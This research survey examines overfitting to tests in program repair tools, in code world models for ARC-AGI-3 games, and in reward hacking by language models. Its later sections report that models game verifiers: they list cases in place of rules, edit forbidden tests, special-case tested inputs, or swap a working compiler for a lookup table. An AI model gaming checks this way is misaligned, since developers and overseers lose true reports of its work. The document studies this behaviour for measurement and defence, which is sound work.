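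GenProg found patches for about 60% of the programs it attempted, and TrpAutoRepair (later renamed RSRepair) found them for 57%. These patches necessarily passed every test the tool had used, but the median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. If a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches built with more of the instructor's tests did better.

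Smith and colleagues print a patch that shows how this happens. A student's function was meant to return the median of three numbers, but it returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg, this time using the six generated tests, removed the condition that identified the first number as the median when the second was smaller and the third was larger. It then added a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first.

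| Input | Median | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | no answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The first row was the only one of the six tests in which the second number was smaller than the first. Its third number happens to be the median, so the new rule passes that test. The patched function passed all six tests but failed two of the instructor's tests that the student's version had passed.

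GenProg normally trims its patches to the smallest set of changes that still passes the tests. In this study, turning the trimming off made no measurable difference to overfitting, and letting several patches for the same bug vote on each answer didn't help GenProg either. The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed but not what the tests were, and their final versions still failed many held-out tests. The difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. The students were beginners writing tiny programs, so the result is not evidence about professional developers.

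Some repair tools use constraint solving instead of trial and error. They work out from the tests what a faulty expression would have to return, write that as constraints, and solve for an expression that satisfies them. Le, Thung and colleagues studied such tools on the student programs and a second collection, and found that these tools overfit too. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the constraints reduce overfitting because they generalize from the tests, but the constraints still come from a finite set of tests, and the tool accepts any expression that satisfies them.

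### Repairs by language models

Language models can draw on more than the test suite. They are trained on a great deal of code and can often infer what a function is for from names and comments, so one would expect fewer repairs that simply delete a feature. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a cautiously optimistic view, citing a recent analysis that found overfitting to be less of a problem than researchers had assumed.

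However, its own scoring can't distinguish correct patches from wrong ones that pass the tests. It samples 15 patches per bug and estimates the chance that at least one of k patches passes all tests. If three of the 15 pass, the estimate is 20% for one patch and 74% for five, even if all three are wrong. Wu and colleagues observe that taking more samples gives a system more chances to find a real fix, but also more chances to find a patch that exploits an incomplete test suite.

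*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classified the errors that language models made when repairing programs, which it calls hallucinations, and found that 16.38% were overfitting patches, which passed all the developer-written tests but were still wrong. Some had conditions that were too broad or too narrow, some repaired only part of the fault, and some contained rules that suited only the tests. Because the figure is a share of faulty repairs, it does not measure how likely a passing patch is to be wrong, which is what a developer would want to know.

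A general rate of that kind may not exist. Wu and colleagues examined 33 studies and declined to combine their figures, because each depends on which patches the researchers looked at and how they judged correctness. Matching the developer's own fix is a common but strict test of correctness. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 patches judged correct were written differently from the developer's.

Many patches that pass the tests are also never labelled right or wrong. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, studied 55,466 candidate patches for 488 bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. Most of the patches came from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained for repair. A test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right, so a passing patch stays unlabelled until somebody reviews it or shows that it is equivalent to the developer's fix. Researchers often count such patches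 as wrong. Under that convention, one method of choosing among patches beat its rivals in all 16 comparisons. When Nafis allowed the unlabelled patches to be right or wrong in any combination, the method was certain to win only 12 of them.

Testing can also reject correct patches. Language models often reproduce the developer's fix exactly, and such a copy must pass if the testing setup is sound. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced exact copies, the archived results recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. These failures came from the testing setup and would make GPT-4 look worse at repair than it was. A model that produces an exact copy may also have seen the fix during training. Wu and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting to tests, because a remembered fix can be correct and still be poor evidence that the model can repair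 a new bug.

### Can a wrong patch still be useful?

Qi and colleagues think incorrect patches can still help developers, even though they did much to discredit them. A deletion that makes a failing test pass must affect something connected with the fault. Kali produced plausible but wrong patches for 24 bugs. By their classification, 13 of these changed the same line as the developer's fix, five changed the same function, and five more changed code linked to the fix in some other way. Only one gave no useful information. Knowing the right line can save a developer a lot of searching in a large, unfamiliar program.

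But this benefit depends on the developer knowing that the patch only shows where the bug might be. In the libtiff bug, one of the 13, Kali changed the right line, but anyone who accepted the change as a repair would have reopened the security hole. Kali's users at least know that it only removes functionality. A patch that looks like a finished repair is harder to recognize as wrong, and *ComPass* (2026), a paper on sorting correct patches from overfitted ones, cites earlier studies in which overfitting patches needed substantial manual inspection and made debugging less efficient. A tool could get most of the benefit by presenting such a patch as a suspected bug location and leaving the repair to the developer.

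## Do world models that replay the past perfectly predict new situations?

Unlike a repair tool, which works from a test suite somebody else wrote, an agent in an unfamiliar game has to collect its own history, one move at a time. It also needs a model that predicts the results of moves it has not made yet. A language model can write the game's rules as a program that takes the current screen and an action and returns the next screen. If the program passes a replay check against the collected history, the agent can use it to search for a winning sequence of moves without making any in the real game.

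The search depends on what the program returns for untried moves, and the replay check covers none of them.

### From WorldCoder to ARC-AGI-3

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that builds a Python program of its world from its own interactions. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this was unusual because other systems had a language model simulate the world at every step, whereas WorldCoder has it write a simulation that runs without further calls to the model. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) combined code writing with a tree search over candidate programs, and used feedback from running them to correct errors.

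By 2026 much of this work had moved to ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, describes turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they used program length to check that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

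The benchmark scores each completed level by dividing the number of moves first-time human players make by the number the agent makes, then squaring the result, up to a cap. An agent that takes 80 moves where people take 40 gets a quarter of the credit. Thinking and running code do not lower the score. In March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1%. By November, according to Lehmann and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a set of games that the foundation does not publish, using a setup that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

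In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave a coding agent a replay check and a tool that carried out plans and stopped as soon as the real screen differed from the predicted one. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games. Other agents also keep rules as code. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes one that stores part of its memory as scripts because it can run a script against the recorded history and revise it when the two disagree. Skoutnev and colleagues mention an agent that invented replay checking without being told to.

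WorldCoder had a second condition, called optimism. The program should fit the past and also imply that the agent can reach some reward. This can expose an error that a replay check misses. In one ARC-AGI-3 game that Lehmann and colleagues describe, an agent had kept a rule from earlier levels that pistons extend downward. It searched all 6,888 states its program could reach and found no way to win. People can solve every level, so the program had to contain an error. The agent then tried the rule that a piston extends away from the surface it is attached to. Its next moves confirmed this, and it finished the level in 45 moves, compared with a human baseline of 132.

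### How Twin plays

Rodionov's agent could bypass its checks, because it also had direct access to the game. Skoutnev and colleagues removed that option in Twin. Its harness, the fixed software around the language model, controls every scored move. Twin starts each game with a program that predicts that nothing ever changes, and then repeats these steps:

1. The harness replays every recorded transition in the program. If any cell is wrong, it reports the error and blocks scored moves until the agent has corrected the program.
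2. Once the program passes, the harness searches inside it for the shortest route to a screen that the program classifies as a win, looking up to eight moves ahead.
3. Before each real move, the harness stores a hash of the predicted screen. A hash is a short code computed from the prediction, so nobody can change the prediction afterwards without detection.
4. If the real screen matches, the plan continues. If it differs, the plan stops, the transition joins the record as a counterexample, and the agent returns to step 1.

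If the search finds no route, the harness proposes a reachable screen that might be the goal, or the agent makes a move just to learn something. These exploratory moves made up 7.1% of the total.

Skoutnev and colleagues compare this loop to counterexample-guided synthesis, with the real game as the verifier. The comparison is limited because a verifier with a full specification can look for errors on any input, while the game can reveal errors only on moves the agent makes.

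Twin cleared 179 of 183 levels and scored 93.3 out of 100. The same coding agent without the harness cleared 148 levels and scored 61.1. Because that baseline lacks the program, the replay check, the planning and the stopping rule together, the comparison doesn't measure what the replay check contributes. The language model's training data ended in February 2026 and the full set of games came out in March, so Twin is unlikely to have remembered most of them. However, Lehmann and colleagues note that three of the 25 games had been public since July 2025.

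The check gives less support to the agent's idea of how to win, because only completed levels show what a win looks like. The runs contained 179 completed levels, compared with 11,557 graded moves that showed how the game changes. In one game, the agent's first test for a win was a memorized picture of a finished board. When the next level began, the test accepted the unsolved opening board, and the agent had to rewrite the test as a general condition. Across all 25 games, the programs predicted 646 times that the next move would complete a level, and 138 of those predictions were right.

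### Moves that Twin never made

Skoutnev and colleagues tested whether Twin's final program for each game had only memorized its transitions. They restarted the real game, repeated the agent's moves until they reached a screen it had visited, and took an action the agent had never taken there. They then gave the program the same screen and action, and counted its prediction as exact only if all 4,096 cells were right.

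| Test of the final programs | Number of tests | Exact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded transitions | 11,314 | 99.4% |
| Untried actions on visited screens | 20,790 | 70.1% |
| Probes across levels or games | 98 | 16.3% |

The first figure falls short of 100% mainly because of one game, cn04, which accounts for 64 of the 68 misses. In 22 of the 25 games, the final program reproduced every recorded transition, but the accuracy of these 22 programs on nearby untried actions ranged from 48.0% to 98.8%. A perfect replay therefore did not establish how accurately a program would predict those actions.

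| Game | Recorded transitions reproduced | Untried actions predicted exactly | Levels cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| tu93 | 219 of 219 | 98.8% | 9 of 9 |
| sp80 | 1,001 of 1,001 | 93.9% | 5 of 6 |
| bp35 | 506 of 506 | 92.5% | 9 of 9 |
| cd82 | 87 of 87 | 56.7% | 6 of 6 |
| tr87 | 156 of 156 | 48.0% | 6 of 6 |
| wa30 | 712 of 713 | 9.9% | 9 of 9 |

The sharpest contrast is between tu93 and wa30. The tu93 program predicted all of its recorded transitions correctly and the wa30 program missed only one, but the tu93 program was right about ten times as often on untried actions. Skoutnev and colleagues conclude that the wa30 program had memorized its history.

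Exact matching can make a good program look bad, because one wrong cell makes the whole screen count as wrong. The program for cd82 failed on 43.3% of untried actions, but 90% of the disagreement came from 11 cells in a thin progress bar along the bottom edge. It may have had nearly everything else right. The errors in wa30 do not have such a harmless explanation, since they were spread across the playing area. Counting the share of correct cells would hide them, giving the wa30 program a score of 99.17%, because most of the screen is background that never changes.

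In another respect the test was easy. Every trial began on a screen the agent had visited and used a key or click position it had used somewhere in the same game. The 70.1% therefore measures accuracy close to the agent's own experience. The probes across levels or games went further from that experience, and accuracy dropped to 16.3%. But there were only 98 of these probes, and they included pairs from different games, where a program for one game has no reason to contain the rules of the other. It would help to know how a program that copied the most similar recorded case would score on the untried actions.

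*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tests WARC, a system that adapts to recordings of an unfamiliar game, on seen and unseen transitions. A transition counts as seen only if the recording had already shown the same key pressed in the same position, or the same object clicked in the same cell. With more exposure to the first level, WARC also improved on unseen transitions, which memorization alone could not explain. It predicted known changes in new places more reliably than changes involving new directions or new objects. On the second level, its accuracy was slightly lower for key presses and much lower for clicks.

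Twin predicted more accurately during play than on untried actions. When it first met a combination of screen and action in play, its prediction was exact in 8,210 of 10,392 cases (79.0%). Its accuracy on untried actions was only 70.1%, even though that was measured on the final programs, after all the corrections. A likely reason is that the agent chose its moves during play, usually because its program predicted that they would lead somewhere useful. The moves it avoided may more often have been ones for which its program had no good rule.

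### Winning with a poor model

The wa30 program mispredicted the results of nine in ten untried actions, but Twin still cleared all nine levels of that game in 724 moves, while people took 1,843. In sp80, the program correctly predicted the results of 93.9% of untried actions, but Twin never completed the last level because it could not work out the goal. The game score is therefore not a reliable measure of whether a program has memorized its data.

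Twin can win with a program that predicts poorly because an error usually wastes only one move. The harness stops the plan, and the agent corrects the program before going on. In another game, lp85, only 29% of predictions during play were exact, but Twin still cleared all eight levels in 104 moves, compared with 388 for people.

Without these corrections from the real game, the programs are much less dependable. Skoutnev and colleagues ran the same search in each final program and in the real game, starting six moves before a level's recorded win. Over 174 levels, the search found a way to finish 159 times in the real game and 107 times in the programs. Of those 107 plans, 82 worked when tried in the real game. They also started the search from 150 screens that the agent had never reached. It found 84 plans in the programs, and 65 of them worked. Programs that had only memorized the past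 would not succeed this often, but an agent that had to carry out a whole plan without checking it would often fail.

### Tables that belong in a model

Some of the stored data in these programs is there for a good reason. In bp35, the screen shows fewer than 11 rows of a 28-row map and scrolls with the player. No rule could predict what lay beyond the edge of the screen, so the agent used a move to look and stored the new strip of map in its program. By the end it had stored 56 strips. When Skoutnev and colleagues deleted them all, the program's rules still reproduced 353 of 407 distinct recorded transitions. For places the agent had not seen, the program predicted empty sky and missed nearly every platform and hazard.

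Lehmann and colleagues compared a program their agent wrote for the game ls20 with the game's source code. The player carries a small pattern that changes on contact with certain tiles. The agent wrote patterns as numbers, and the first change it saw was from 179 to 461, at a tile whose pattern was 282. Since 179 + 282 = 461, it proposed that the tile adds its number to the player's. On the next level, this rule predicted 231, after wrapping around at 512, but the result was 413. The agent eventually wrote a lookup table with 24 entries.

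The lookup table was right because its 24 entries cover every pattern that can occur in the game, which steps through six fixed patterns, each in any of four rotations. A lookup table fails on cases it doesn't contain, and here there were none. The addition rule was false, although it looked much more like an explanation.

The same program had no rule for losing a life when the player runs out of moves, and replay did not reveal this gap. The program still matched all 394 graded transitions, allowing for cells it left blank. The check covered only the final, successful attempt at each level, where the missing rule never came into play.

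### More exact models and a lower score

An agent also has to decide how much effort to spend on getting its program to pass. Lehmann and colleagues compared four policies for this in their system, Tycho, all with the language model Claude Opus 4.8:

- Under *no world model*, the agent reasons directly from the recorded history.
- Under *single*, the agent that plays may also write and edit a program when it chooses.
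- Under *orchestrator*, the agent that plays can ask a separate builder to write or repair the program.
- Under *trigger*, the harness calls the builder automatically whenever the program fails its check, and also at the start of each new level and after a fatal move.

In Tycho, a program may leave cells blank where the evidence is insufficient, and the check grades only the cells the program fills in. The accuracy figures below are for predictions that a working program made before the move.

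| Policy | Score | Levels cleared | Accurate predictions | Calls to the builder | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 79.07 | 157 | none made | 0 | $6,110 |
| Single | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | 0 | $7,660 |
| Orchestrator | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | 147 | $6,510 |
| Trigger | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | 1,192 | $9,020 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs, which reproduced 99.97% of the graded transitions by the end of the runs. Yet it scored lower than the other two policies that used a program. Lehmann and colleagues explain that an agent can have a program that reproduces the game's changes without knowing the game's goal or using the program well. In the orchestrator run on a game called sk48, for example, the builder repeatedly reported an exact match with the record, but no level had ended, so it had to guess the goal from pictures on the screen.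 The agent made 314 moves toward wrong goals and cleared no levels.

But this example doesn't explain why trigger came behind. Trigger cleared all eight levels of sk48, and its programs recognized completed levels far more often than the other policies' programs did. A more likely reason is that repairs used up too many calls to the language model. Five of trigger's seven unfinished games ended because the agent ran out of calls, compared with one game under orchestrator. Trigger also made little use of its programs for planning, and only 5.9% of its moves matched a plan returned by the harness's planner. The harness had a working program available before only 52.0% of trigger's moves, so the 88.1% covers about half of them.

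Lehmann and colleagues also prove a small result that helps explain why accuracy does not always predict score. If a program is right about the screen, the available actions and the outcome at every step of a plan, the plan will work, even if the program is wrong about everything else. A program can therefore fail the replay check and still give a good plan. It can also pass the check and give a bad plan, because accuracy on past transitions does not guarantee accuracy on a new route.

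The order of the policies is uncertain because each had only one run. Orchestrator and trigger differed by 5.43 points, with orchestrator ahead in ten games, trigger ahead in four and the rest tied. When Lehmann and colleagues resampled the games to test how much the gap depended on this particular set, the interval ran from −6.73 to 16.44. The difference in accuracy is much larger and clearer than the difference in score.

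### When every policy reaches the ceiling

In November 2026, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models and three runs per condition. The agents completed 1,196 of 1,200 games. Average scores lay between 98.68 and 100 in all 16 combinations of model and policy, including those with no world model. The researchers could no longer distinguish the policies by score, so they compared moves and cost.

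| Language model | Moves with no world model | Moves with automatic repair | Cost with no world model | Cost with automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 | 6,516 | $26 | $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 | 6,277 | $49 | $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 | 7,050 | $142 | $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 | 6,791 | $164 | $449 |

Automatic repair now averaged the fewest moves for every model. Compared game by game, it used 4% to 14% fewer moves than direct reasoning. For the two GPT models, though, its advantage over the other policies with a program was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also used their programs more, with 42% to 79% of moves under automatic repair agreeing with a plan from the harness, up from 5.9% in the first study.

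These results do not overturn the first study, because both the harness and the models had changed. An agent could now commit to several moves at once, and a guard stopped the sequence if a prediction failed. This makes an accurate program more useful. Still, automatic repair is not at a disadvantage with every model and harness. All the games were public, and Lehmann and colleagues had developed Tycho on some of them, so the policies might still differ on harder or unfamiliar games.

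The new scores are even weaker evidence than the old ones of whether the programs generalize. Under the single and orchestrator policies, the two Claude models could have built a world model, but in twelve runs they called the builder once and received one plan from the harness. They sometimes wrote their own search code, but they reached average scores of 98.68 to 100 with almost no use of the programs that a replay check would have tested.

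## When do language models satisfy the checker instead of the task?

The replay check in the last section tested game programs that language models wrote. Developers also use automatic checks to train the models themselves. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts a problem many times, a verifier scores each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the verifier accepts lookup tables as readily as rules, training can teach a model to write lookup tables. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

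### Lists of trains

Helff and colleagues isolated this behaviour with their train puzzles, in which some models listed the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule. In the smallest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The instructions ask for a minimal rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The answer "train 0 goes east" uses no attributes, but it also passes a consistency check because any train that an answer doesn't send east counts as westbound.

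Comparing the answer with a stored correct rule would not work well, since people can write the same rule in many ways. Helff and colleagues instead use *isomorphic perturbation testing*, which checks a single answer twice:

1. The verifier checks the answer on the original puzzle.
2. A program gives every train and car a new name, so that train 0 becomes t1 and train 1 becomes t2. Colours and other attributes stay the same.
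3. The verifier checks the same answer on the renamed puzzle.

| Answer | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| Train 0 goes east | Pass | Fail |

The rule passes because t1 still has a red car, but the list fails because there is no longer a train 0. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose internals and reasoning are not public.

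Renaming catches only the lookup tables that refer to trains by name. The rule "A train goes east if it has no blue car" also passes both checks, and distinguishing it from the red-car rule would require a third train, say with a green car. In a larger puzzle, a model could describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths. That answer would effectively be a lookup table, but it would still pass after renaming. The shortcut counts may therefore miss some memorizing.

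### Which models take the shortcut

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. These are some of the results:

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 81.8% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 79.5% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 67.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 54.8% | 0 |
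| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 47.0% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | 38.5% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 45.0% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 47.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumably not | 41.2% | 0 |

None of the eight models listed as trained without RLVR took any shortcuts, but the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo 3 models took no shortcuts despite RLVR training, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

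Shortcuts became much more common on difficult puzzles. Helff and colleagues count 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. (The counts in their table add up to 41 and 459. For GPT-5 mini at high effort, their text gives 84 shortcuts and the table gives 83.) Most of the shortcuts came from GPT-5 nano, but the pattern holds without it, with 4 in the easier levels and 128 in the harder ones.

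The effect of effort is harder to interpret. Helff and colleagues suggest that a model given more computation may use some of it to find shortcuts. But GPT-5 mini also found real rules for about 247 more puzzles at high effort than at low effort, three times the increase in shortcuts. Among the hardest 250 puzzles, a quarter of the total, it failed to find a correct rule for about 140 at high effort and gave a list for 59 of those. This fits the researchers' view that the model falls back on a list when it cannot find a rule. At low effort, however, it failed on about 230 of the same puzzles and never gave a list, so difficulty alone doesn't produce shortcuts.

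Some lists were worded as rules. GPT-5 once answered that a train goes east if it has one of several particular cars, and named each car. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model worded its list as a rule because the instructions asked for one.

The researchers keep a public leaderboard, *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which had 56 entries as of July 2026, some of them for the same model at different effort settings. Thirty had no shortcuts, including GPT-5.4 Mini and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 80.8% of the puzzles with real rules. A model can therefore be good at these puzzles without taking shortcuts. Nine entries had more than ten shortcuts, and eight of those were for OpenAI models. More effort did not always mean more shortcuts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B took 4 at low effort, 57 at medium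 and 11 at high. The leaderboard had no models from autumn 2026.

### Changing only the verifier

Comparing finished models cannot show that the verifier caused the shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways. So Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a small Olmo model with 7 billion parameters on the training puzzles. The runs differed only in the verifier that supplied the reward, which checked answers on the original puzzle in one run and on the renamed puzzle in the other. The researchers tracked both scores (out of 10) throughout each run.

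In the first run, the two scores rose together for about 250 training steps. Then the score on the original puzzles kept climbing while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, which means the model was earning a growing share of its reward from answers that named particular trains. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

This is good evidence that training with a verifier that accepts lists can lead a model to write them, but it comes from one pair of runs, with one small model and one kind of puzzle. Helff and colleagues say larger models may behave differently. The remedy also depends on the names of trains being arbitrary, so that a program can change them without changing the task. Programming tasks rarely have such names, because their test inputs are usually numbers or text that the code being tested has to process.

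### Tests that contradict the task

Coding agents can usually read the tests for their task, and they can write a program that passes by treating the tested inputs as special cases. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents do this, using programming tasks whose tests no correct program can pass. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style exercises, and SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. A language model altered the tests in one of two ways. A *one-off* change replaces one correct answer with a wrong one. A *conflicting* change keeps the correct answer and adds a test that demands a different answer for the same input.

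This is like changing the doubling machine's record from "3 gives 6" to "3 gives 7". The rule "double the input" now fails, but a lookup table or a special-cased patch passes. Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating because the agents were told to follow the written description over the tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks made from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks made from LiveCodeBench. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models edited the tests too, but they also wrote special cases for the tested inputs, changed how the program compared values, or made it return different answers for the same input on successive calls.

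Preventing edits to the tests therefore helped with Claude Opus 4.1 but left the other methods available. Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

How often the models cheated depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest wording and 1% under the strictest. The loosest wording asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the 92% may reflect a contradictory request. But GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated more than 85% of the time when Zhong and colleagues removed the request to pass the tests. Even when the strictest wording told the models to stop and explain any flawed test, o3 cheated on 33% of tasks. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording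 reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Letting the agents flag the task for a human and stop was more effective there. In the main experiments, an agent that failed the tests got the results back and had to try again. With the option to stop, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

The models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks, the opposite of the pattern in the train puzzles. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even an agent that is only trying to pass needs time to understand a difficult bug in a large codebase. Listing trains, by contrast, takes no more insight for a hard puzzle than for an easy one.

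Newer models have lower rates on similar evaluations, but still well above zero. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for the company's own impossible tasks:

| Model and type of task | No special instruction | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
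| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer's screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |

In the last row, the cheating rate was higher with the instruction, so the instruction is not a dependable safeguard. These figures and those from *ImpossibleBench* come from tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, so they are probably much higher than the rate of cheating on ordinary tasks.

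### Visible and hidden tests

A more direct way to study ordinary tasks is to let an agent work with one set of tests and then score its program on another. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this with 30 large projects, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. Each project has a written specification. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. In a database project, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may need both in a single query. The measure is

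gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Here are three of the programs that the agents wrote:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, first version | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler, version the search selected | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database | 100% | 35% | 65 |

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. The agent's first version did this, though not very well. The second was a lookup table that recognized each visible test program and returned a stored output. The software around the agent kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded a working compiler for a table that could not handle any other program. The table was also shorter, at 2,900 lines compared with 7,900.

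Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. The database is a more typical case. The agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts could not share information when a query needed several of them. Each part worked on its own and contained no stored answers, so the failure is closer to the sound rule with a missing part than to memorizing.

Zhao and colleagues' use of "reward hacking" for the whole gap seems too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a solution that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones counts as hacking only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. The compiler would meet this definition, but the database as described would not.

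One experiment in *SpecBench* supports the stricter definition. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. This cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and several others barely changed. If the agents had neglected combinations only because nothing tested them, the gap should have shrunk in most projects. Many of the agents apparently could not build a program in which the features worked together, even when they saw tests for it. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also suggests a lack of ability.

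The gap between visible and hidden test scores is a problem for anyone who relies on the visible tests, whatever its cause. With Claude Code running Opus 4.6, visible scores were nearly perfect, but hidden scores were 43 to 48 points lower. Larger projects tended to have larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points among projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

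Zhao and colleagues cite two results that link cheating to training. In a benchmark by Thaman, models exploited tasks 0.6% of the time before reinforcement learning and 13.9% after. *Countdown-Code* found that if just 1% of a model's initial training examples contained cheating, later training with RLVR led to severe reward hacking.

### When the tests are at fault

An agent can also pass the tests with a wrong program without gaming them. On SWE-bench, agents normally see the bug report but not the tests, so they can't fit their code to them. When a wrong patch passes, it is usually because the tests are too weak, as with the wrong patches from older repair tools.

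Auditors have found many such patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early study that found 12.75% of 251 patches were wrong but passed, and another that found an average of 7.8% across three systems. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

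In one task, code passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference solution converts the password to text first. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues caught these patches by testing them with a password stored as a number.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) gives a higher figure. An auditor wrote new tests for each passing patch, looking for inputs on which the patch and the reference solution behaved differently, and overturned 26.8% of the patches. But a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong if the bug report leaves the behaviour open, so stricter tests can reject correct patches. According to Wu and colleagues, *SWE-ABS* found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference solution, and corrected those tests before counting. The audits'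 figures depend partly on how hard the auditors looked, so the increase from 7.8% to 26.8% does not mean that agents have become worse.

Tests written for a particular solution can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks), or at least 16% of the full benchmark. In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

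OpenAI recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Tests that were too weak were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the AI-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Other researchers have since revised 102 of the tasks, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that 75 of those had tests that were too narrow.

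These faults make it harder to identify gaming. If a test requires an arbitrary name, a model can pass only by guessing it, reading it in the tests or remembering it from training. OpenAI found evidence of remembering when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced a setting the hidden tests required. Given a short hint, it also reproduced the exact fix for another task. Models from Anthropic and Google recalled fixes too.

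Hidden tests don't reveal when a model has recalled a fix from its training data instead of working it out, because the remembered fix is usually correct.

### Special cases that the task requires

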